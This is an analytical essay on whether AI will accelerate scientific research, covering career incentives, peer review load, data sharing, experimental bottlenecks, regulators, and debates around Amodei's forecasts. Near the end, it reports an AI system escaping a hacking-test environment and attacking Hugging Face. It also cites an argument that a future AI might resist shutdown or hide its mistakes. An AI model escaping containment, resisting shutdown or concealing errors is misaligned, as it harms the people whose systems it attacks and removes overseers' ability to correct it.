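Universities judge scientists largely by their papers and grants, which are easy to count, while the importance of a discovery may not be clear until decades later. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Peter Higgs said that he wouldn't have been productive enough to get a job in modern academia. If AI saves a young biologist three months, she could spend them on a question that may lead nowhere or on two more safe papers. The papers will help her more at her next job interview, however good the AI is.

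The incentive can also reward papers that hardly anyone needs. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study by Spick and colleagues of papers based on 36 large biomedical datasets. They used the trend before 2023 to forecast the number of papers, then compared the forecast with the number that appeared. Their results suggest a surge of formulaic papers that may be systematic, AI-assisted and still accelerating.

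Grant applications show something similar. cpwalker reports on a January 2026 preprint about proposals to two American funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation. The more AI had contributed to a proposal, the more it resembled work the agency had recently funded. At the NIH, proposals with more AI input were also more likely to win funding and led to more papers, but not more breakthroughs. AI use was not randomly assigned, so better organised teams may account for some of this. The findings are still close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

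The NIH has forbidden its reviewers to use AI to evaluate proposals, and warned that it won't treat applications written substantially by AI as original work. cpwalker expects reviewers who can no longer tell polished proposals apart to rely more on reputation. Thirty institutions already account for 42% of research spending in American higher education.

Slow grant decisions can limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a funder takes nine months to decide on a project, and AI cuts the project's analysis from six months to one week. The team still has to wait nine months before it can hire anyone. If the first result suggests a better experiment that the grant doesn't cover, the team may have to apply again and wait another nine months.

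Another worry is that scientists get much more credit for solving problems than for helping others understand them. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other people left the field. He thought plenty of interesting questions remained, but newcomers found his papers hard to follow and saw little credit left to win. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI could drive people out of other fields in the same way. However, Thurston blamed both the reward system and the way he had written up his results, and AI might help explain results more clearly.

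### Can peer review cope with more papers?

Before a journal publishes a paper, it usually asks a few specialists to review it. Hebenstreit and colleagues cited a figure of about six hours per report, so a submission with three reviewers takes 18 hours of other people's time. For the system to balance, a scientist who submits two papers a year has to write six reviews, which takes 36 hours. If AI lets everyone submit six papers a year, each scientist has to write 18 reviews, which takes 108 hours. When people can't or won't do this, authors wait longer or get more superficial reviews. Rejected papers add to the work because authors often send them to another journal, which has to find new reviewers.

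Lovén (2026) notes in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* that submissions to the three main machine-learning conferences have already grown several-fold over the past decade. Long before language models were involved, controlled experiments found that reviewers at these conferences often disagreed about the same paper. By one estimate, AI substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the reviews at recent AI conferences. Mathematicians also faced a large increase in papers to check in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.

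Lovén argues that journals, funders and universities exist largely to ration expert attention and to certify that somebody competent has judged a piece of work. AI can now write text that looks like such a judgment with almost no effort, even if nobody has checked the work. Authors use it to make papers more persuasive and reviewers use it to get through them, so neither side gains much. Readers can also infer less from a journal's acceptance of a paper than they used to.

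Reviewers rarely look at a paper's code or data, which is where AI-based research often goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor found that misuse of machine learning had caused errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Another team examined over 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19 and found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. Asking authors to publish their data isn't enough. When researchers recomputed the results in one journal issue whose articles carried "open data" badges, they could fully reproduce only one article in 14.

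Better tools could fix some of this. Lovén thinks the tightest limit is what he calls integration capacity, the amount of AI judgment readers will accept before they stop trusting the journals that rely on it. He may be right, but he knows of nobody who measures this capacity systematically.

### Why scientists keep data to themselves

Researchers tend to use AI where data are plentiful, so the willingness to collect and share data affects which sciences it can help. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, argue that social and institutional factors are often the main constraint on AI in research. A well-organised dataset can stay useful for decades, whereas most models are soon replaced. Yet universities give little credit for the tedious work of cleaning and labelling data, and funders do not insist on common formats, so data from different laboratories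 are hard to combine.

Scientists often promise to share their data and code but don't. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in one check of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had made this promise, 93% never shared them. In another check, researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and received responses for only 44%.

AlphaFold shows how much shared data and a common test can help. Its developers had the public archive of protein structures and CASP, a recurring contest that defined the problem and scored every entrant in the same way. Channing and Ghosh undervalue the model when they consider this groundwork the critical contribution, since many teams had the same archive and contest. But most fields have neither, and a better model would not create them.

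Companies have a further reason for secrecy, because publishing their failed experiments could save a competitor money. Those failures are often the most informative results. cpwalker gives the example of Toyota engineers who found in 2020 that the solid material in their experimental batteries was cracking in a way existing theory had not predicted. Academic partners at Vanderbilt University used the finding to revise the theory, and the revised theory led to better design rules.

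The MELLODDY project tested whether rival drug companies could learn from each other's data without revealing it. Ten companies trained models on 2.6 billion confidential data points using federated learning, which keeps each company's data on its own computers and shares only what the model has learned from them. The companies' predictions improved, so commercial secrecy is partly a technical problem, at least where companies hold similar data and want similar predictions. It is less clear that the method would help with an oddity like Toyota's cracks, which somebody has to notice and describe.

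### Shared knowledge and the Industrial Revolution

cpwalker uses the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, to argue that this kind of exchange decides whether a burst of discovery lasts. Mokyr separates knowledge of why something works from knowledge of how to make it. In the eighteenth century, letters, encyclopaedias and local societies brought the two together, in what he calls the Industrial Enlightenment. The potter Josiah Wedgwood wrote to the chemist Antoine Lavoisier about glazes and kilns and improved his manufacturing as a result. At meetings of German "economic societies", a provincial dyer could learn the chemistry behind a better process, and a chemist could find out what problems dyers had.

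According to Mokyr, earlier waves of invention died out because they lacked this exchange between scholarship and practice. Once it existed, the process became self-sustaining, because practical problems gave scholars new questions and the answers improved practice, which raised further questions.

cpwalker thinks AI makes one half of the exchange much easier, because an engineer can now ask a model to explain an unfamiliar field. The other half may get harder. When James Watt's steam engine lost steam, he could check the seals and the fuel himself before deciding that he needed a theorist. An engineer who relies on an automated tool may not be able to tell a real anomaly from a model's mistake. cpwalker suggests a reporting system like the one that doctors use for unexpected reactions to drugs. Engineers would report failed predictions, and researchers would look for patterns in them.

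One historical episode can't prove that open exchange caused the growth, since much else changed in the same century. Mokyr's argument is also about growth over generations. Amodei's forecast covers five to ten years, and AI might find enough unused knowledge in the existing literature to keep discovery going that long. A large company with its own laboratories can also run the whole cycle internally, with its engineers reporting surprises directly to its scientists. Outsiders would then learn only what the company chose to publish.

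### Can institutions adapt?

Optimists can answer that AI will help with reviewing as well as writing. Two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, already use it to look for errors in published papers. The economist Gauti Eggertsson says that replicating a paper used to take him weeks, and that he can now do it in an evening or a few days with Claude Code.

Lovén proposes that AI check whether the numbers agree, the citations exist and the code runs, while people judge whether the result is interesting and the reasoning sound. This should help reviewers more than authors, because better writing can't make faulty code reproduce a result. Somebody still has to act on the errors these checks find. Volunteers repaired the plotting bug in the dispute over disruptiveness within months, but the critics waited almost three years for *Nature* to publish their correction.

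A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it describes the language models of July 2025, whereas the heads of AI companies are talking about much more capable systems. This is a good reply to the worry about errors, which better models should reduce, but a weaker one to the worries about attention and careers, because better models could also fill journals faster.

Companies can bypass much of the academic system because they can fund a project without waiting for a grant panel, and their staff don't need to publish papers to keep their jobs. Mitra Chem, a start-up that uses machine learning to develop battery materials, claims to have cut the time from laboratory to production by 90%. But companies have their own incentives. They withhold failed results that could be useful to others, and Narayanan and Kapoor accuse AI companies of chasing headlines about discoveries to win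 favourable treatment from governments. The dispute over the enzyme system that Claude found shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check such a claim.

Scientific institutions have changed faster when reforms were required than when they were voluntary. In 2004 a group of medical journal editors began requiring clinical trials to be registered, which transformed how researchers report them. Lovén describes the uptake of voluntary reforms over a decade as steady but slow. One such reform is the registered report, in which a journal assesses a study's plan before anyone knows the results, so researchers have less reason to seek a striking finding.

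Lovén would therefore like funders to give grants only to scientists who publish in journals that verify results, provided somebody also audits the journals' checks. He cites the credit-rating agencies as a warning. Regulations required investors to use the agencies' ratings whether or not they were accurate, which helped the agencies keep selling bad ratings until the market in complex securities collapsed.

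As AI makes papers easier to produce, universities may be forced to rely less on paper counts when they judge researchers, a change that decades of complaints have not brought about. Some AI researchers are already named on nearly 100 papers a year, and a hiring committee can learn little from such a number. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that universities could count only work that is hard to automate, such as new theories, but they expect scientists to game any new measure too.

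## Would a more capable AI remove these limits by itself?

AI speeds up research, but experiments, trials, journals and regulators still delay it. These delays may have nothing to do with how capable AI is, or they may exist only because AI isn't capable enough yet. People who disagree about this often accept the same facts but differ over what counts as AI solving a problem alone.

### Three meanings of "alone"

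AI working "by itself" could mean that laboratories keep their present instruments, regulators keep their rules, and AI adds only thinking. Amdahl's law caps the speed-up in this case.

"Alone" could also mean that AI makes the other changes itself. It would design instruments and robots, order the parts, direct the people who assemble them and persuade a regulator to accept a new kind of evidence. Amodei's "country of geniuses" fits this meaning, because he defined it as able to do anything a person can do remotely, including directing experiments and controlling laboratory equipment.

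Or it could mean that AI would eventually solve the remaining problems. This is a much weaker claim, because human scientists might solve most of them without AI, given enough centuries.

| Problem | Nothing else changes | AI also builds and persuades | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Often | Often | Often |
| What dark matter consists of | Only if existing data hold the answer | Once new detectors have run | Probably, if it leaves a detectable trace |
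| Whether a new drug harms the liver after five years | After five years of use | Sooner, if a reliable early marker exists | Yes |
| How an unrecorded dead language sounded | Partly at best | Partly at best | Partly at best |

Transformer's article on cancer slips between two claims when it says that no number of geniuses in data centres can break through certain obstacles, "at least not as quickly as Amodei expects". The first is that AI can't do it, and the second is only that it will take longer than Amodei expects. The article also raises the objection that billions of superintelligences with armies of robots would need fewer measurements. That may be true, but it depends on new equipment, the robots, as well as more capable AI.

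Some results take time to confirm, whoever produces them. Amodei forecast that AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, and added in a footnote that even if it did, people might not know by then.

### Getting around the limits

Amodei expects the limits to matter most at the start. Over time, he wrote, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", although physical laws stay fixed. For example, AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. He has in mind a virtual biologist that also decides which experiments to run and invents new ways to measure things, and he thinks critics are wrong to picture AI as only a tool for analysing other people's data.

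He called it the key question how fast this would happen and in what order. A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that AI supplies all the thinking a field can use, so that progress keeps pace with the number of experiments its laboratories can run. If that number doubles every T years, ten years bring

T (2^(10/T) − 1) / ln 2

years of progress at today's rate. Doubling every two years gives about 89 years of progress, near the top of Amodei's range of 50 to 100. Doubling every five years gives only about 22. The model leaves out fixed waiting times and the growing difficulty of new ideas, both of which would lower the totals. So his forecast could fail simply because people and machines can't build and staff laboratories quickly enough, even if AI is as intelligent as he expects.

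Three commenters on LessWrong, a web forum where many people discuss AI, thought Amodei's essay gave the limits too much weight. One objected that he seemed to assume AI would stay only a little smarter than the best humans for years, and said nothing requires progress to stop there. Another noted that Amodei does expect AI to keep improving, but expects other factors to limit the effect. This commenter did not see how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks could not be overcome, when AI could put far more intellectual labour into them than our civilisation has put into any topic. A third thought human-like robots would speed up experiments at least tenfold.

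Nobody has shown that the bottlenecks are permanent, but extra labour from AI helps only if there is a shortcut to find. There may well be a good substitute for many animal tests. But without a reliable early marker of a treatment's effects, there is probably no substitute for waiting ten years to see what it does.

Robots are also further from being able to do laboratory work than the third commenter implies. Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit points out that nobody can yet reproduce anything like the human hand, and according to Transformer, robots will probably need years, if not decades, before they can handle wriggling mouse pups. Part of the problem is AI capability, since a robot needs a good controller as well as a good hand.

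### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

The argument between Patel and Amodei over whether diffusion is "cope" raised the same question about products. Patel (2025) had set out his side more fully two months before the interview, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately. Byrnes argued that an AI with the full range of human abilities could fit in the same way.

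Patel also argued that AI companies earn about a ten-thousandth of the tens of trillions of dollars paid to knowledge workers each year because their models are nowhere near as capable as people. He exaggerated the gap, since Anthropic alone was taking in nearly $10 billion a year by then, but a thousandfold gap would support his argument just as well.

In one of Patel's examples, a biologist said over dinner that she had recently had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the small tasks change from day to day. Training a model for each task would take more work than it saved, whereas people learn such tasks on the job.

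This kind of delay comes from a gap in AI's capability, though it looks like a laboratory bottleneck, and it would shrink if AI learned as people do. Amodei told Patel in February that there was a good chance of solving this within a year or two, and that AI could get most of the way without a solution. Patel had guessed that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

Amodei answered the charge of "cope" by saying that diffusion "doesn't exclusively have to do with limitations on the AI models". For example, a company may have an old program that checks its software before release. Claude could rewrite it, but somebody has to ask for that, and it takes time. Amodei did not think even the country of geniuses would be an "infinitely compelling product".

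A thought experiment supports him. If developers stopped improving their models tomorrow, years of further growth in the use of AI seem far more likely than an early plateau, because people would keep finding out what the existing models can do. If slow adoption were only an excuse for weak models, use would soon level off, because firms would already be using AI for everything it does well. So slow diffusion is a real barrier, even if the models also have weaknesses.

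But Amodei's forecasts of impact seem too small given his forecasts of capability. He allowed for up to five years between the arrival of the country of geniuses and trillions of dollars in revenue. A country of geniuses could write the security review, replace the old software and prepare the briefing for the executive. If large firms still took years to adopt such a system, it would probably be less capable than he describes. He could reply that the executive still has to read the briefing and agree, and that one slow step can hold up the rest. That is a fair reply for a single firm but a weaker one for a whole economy, because new companies could start without the old software or the reluctant executive.

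Comparing AI with newly hired scientists helps to tell the two kinds of limit apart. If a laboratory could hire a thousand brilliant scientists, they would quickly clear the backlog of slides, code and unwritten papers. Where AI can't yet do this work, the limit is its capability. But the scientists would still have to wait for the mice to age and the ethics committee to meet, and so would an AI that merely matched them.

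### What stays scarce when thinking is cheap?

The fullest argument against Amodei's view comes from DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory. He assumes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer, then asks what would still limit science. His answer is a "scarcity inversion", in which reasoning becomes plentiful and four other things become the constraints.

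His example is a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. The programme picks six to make (selection), but only two fit the instrument's schedule (physical access). Scientists must connect the measurements to calibration records, processing history and the assumptions in their models before they call a composition a success (validation). The project leader may also have to choose between the candidate scientists would learn the most from and the one an urgent programme needs (institutional choice).

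If the agents proposed a million compositions instead of 10,000, the instrument would still test only two. The extra proposals would help only if those two were better.

DeBardeleben considers an objection to his own argument, that capable agents should make selection and validation easier too. He answers that some tasks depend on things that inference can't supply. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

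The argument suits his employer because, if it is right, national laboratories will become more valuable as AI improves. But he admits that the laboratories have no special advantage on problems that need only computers and public information.

### How much scarcity would survive better AI?

Much of the difficulty with selection seems to come from flaws in current systems. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues, who ran a hypothesis generator for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped moving further from its starting point. Another team found that automatic methods for ranking hypotheses were still far from reliable. More capable AI could fix both problems.

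Choosing experiments better can greatly reduce the number needed, but not to zero. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations for a disease and each experiment gives a yes or no answer. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If every experiment could rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten would be enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each experiment takes two months and they run one after another, that cuts the time from about 83 years to 20 months. No strategy for choosing yes-or-no experiments can do much better than ten on average. An AI could go lower only by using existing data to rule out explanations beforehand, or by designing experiments that reveal more than a yes or a no.

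DeBardeleben also warns that the projects in a programme may each look sensible but all share one mistaken assumption. Asking several AI models may not reveal the mistake, since they often learn from the same data. He would reserve some laboratory time for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong. A more capable AI might suspect the assumption sooner, but someone would still have to test it.

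Whether more capable AI alone would remove the limit on physical access depends more on what "alone" means. If AI has only today's equipment, DeBardeleben is right that more reasoning doesn't produce more beam time. If AI can also design robots and direct the building of new facilities, the shortage becomes a delay whose length depends on money, materials and construction. With no deadline, the only measurements still out of reach would be impossible ones, such as observing a unique event that everyone missed.

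Old records fall in between. Transformer describes biomedical measurements kept in paper notebooks and on floppy disks, and the chemist Derek Lowe doubts that anyone can fully sort them out. A more capable AI might recover much more from these records than people have, but it couldn't recover a variable that nobody wrote down.

Validation depends mainly on whether a prediction can count as evidence. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) says that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is not the same as evidence that a drug will help patients, and that the FDA should test whether a model is credible for the specific decision it supports. A model that passes such a test does provide some evidence. Suppose that 55% of drugs entering Phase III work, and that in past trials a model predicted success for 95% of the drugs that worked and 5% of those that didn't. If it predicts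 success for a new drug, that drug has about a 96% chance of working.

Regulators could reasonably ask for a smaller trial in that case. But the model's record comes from earlier trials, so it is weaker evidence about a drug that works in a new way. Companies would have to keep running some trials to check whether the model was still right. AI could therefore make validation much cheaper without replacing it.

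### Who has the authority to decide?

Institutional choice differs from the other scarcities because evidence can't give anyone the right to decide. DeBardeleben cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who treated the choice among feasible scientific projects as a question of values. An AI can estimate what scientists would learn from each experiment and whom it would help, but someone with authority still has to choose among those aims and take responsibility for the result.

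A legislature could let an AI system approve early clinical trials or allocate telescope time, and the wait for a committee would largely disappear. In that sense, the scarcity comes from rules that people made. But an AI doesn't gain the authority to make these decisions by becoming better at them. Legislators would have to vote to give it that authority.

An earlier paper, DeBardeleben's *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), gives legislators a reason to hesitate. A scientist tempted to weaken an error check to make a failed simulation look successful knows that this could end her career, which may stop her. Engineers can train an AI system to behave well, and they can alter it or switch it off after a mistake, but it has no career to lose and does not bear consequences as she does.

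One objection is that future AI might care about its reputation or continued existence, so penalties would deter it. DeBardeleben replies that such an AI might also resist being shut down or hide its mistakes. Another objection is that it is enough to hold the company responsible, as people already do with autopilots and medical devices. He partly agrees, but says liability prevents harm only if it leads the company to install safeguards before anything goes wrong.

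For routine decisions, the comparison with autopilots seems stronger than he allows. If an AI had approved 10,000 early trials with fewer patients harmed than under human committees, it would be hard to defend the committees on the grounds that their members can lose their jobs. His caution makes more sense for rare, irreversible decisions, because no such record can exist for them.

An AI that gets around obstacles may also get around ones that people want to keep. According to DeBardeleben, the OpenAI system that attacked Hugging Face was looking for solutions to a test of hacking skills, and had escaped from the test environment through an unknown security flaw. Amodei writes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people. If so, the rules on trials would still limit it until people changed them, though it could argue for changing them.

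Greater capability can create new institutional limits. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it reported little misbehaviour by either. But it released Mythos, the less restricted model, only to approved users because of the damage Mythos could do to computer systems. The US government later barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone.

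Amodei's proposals for medicine also rely on people to change the rules. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI might improve the clinical trial system or help to create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. He assumed then a delay of about a year per drug, so Teslo's criticism of one-year trials has more basis in that essay than in the interview. By June 2026, Amodei was asking regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI simulations. He still expected more effective drugs to shorten some trials without any reform, but he would hardly need to ask regulators for new standards if AI could remove the remaining delays by itself within the five to ten years of his forecast.
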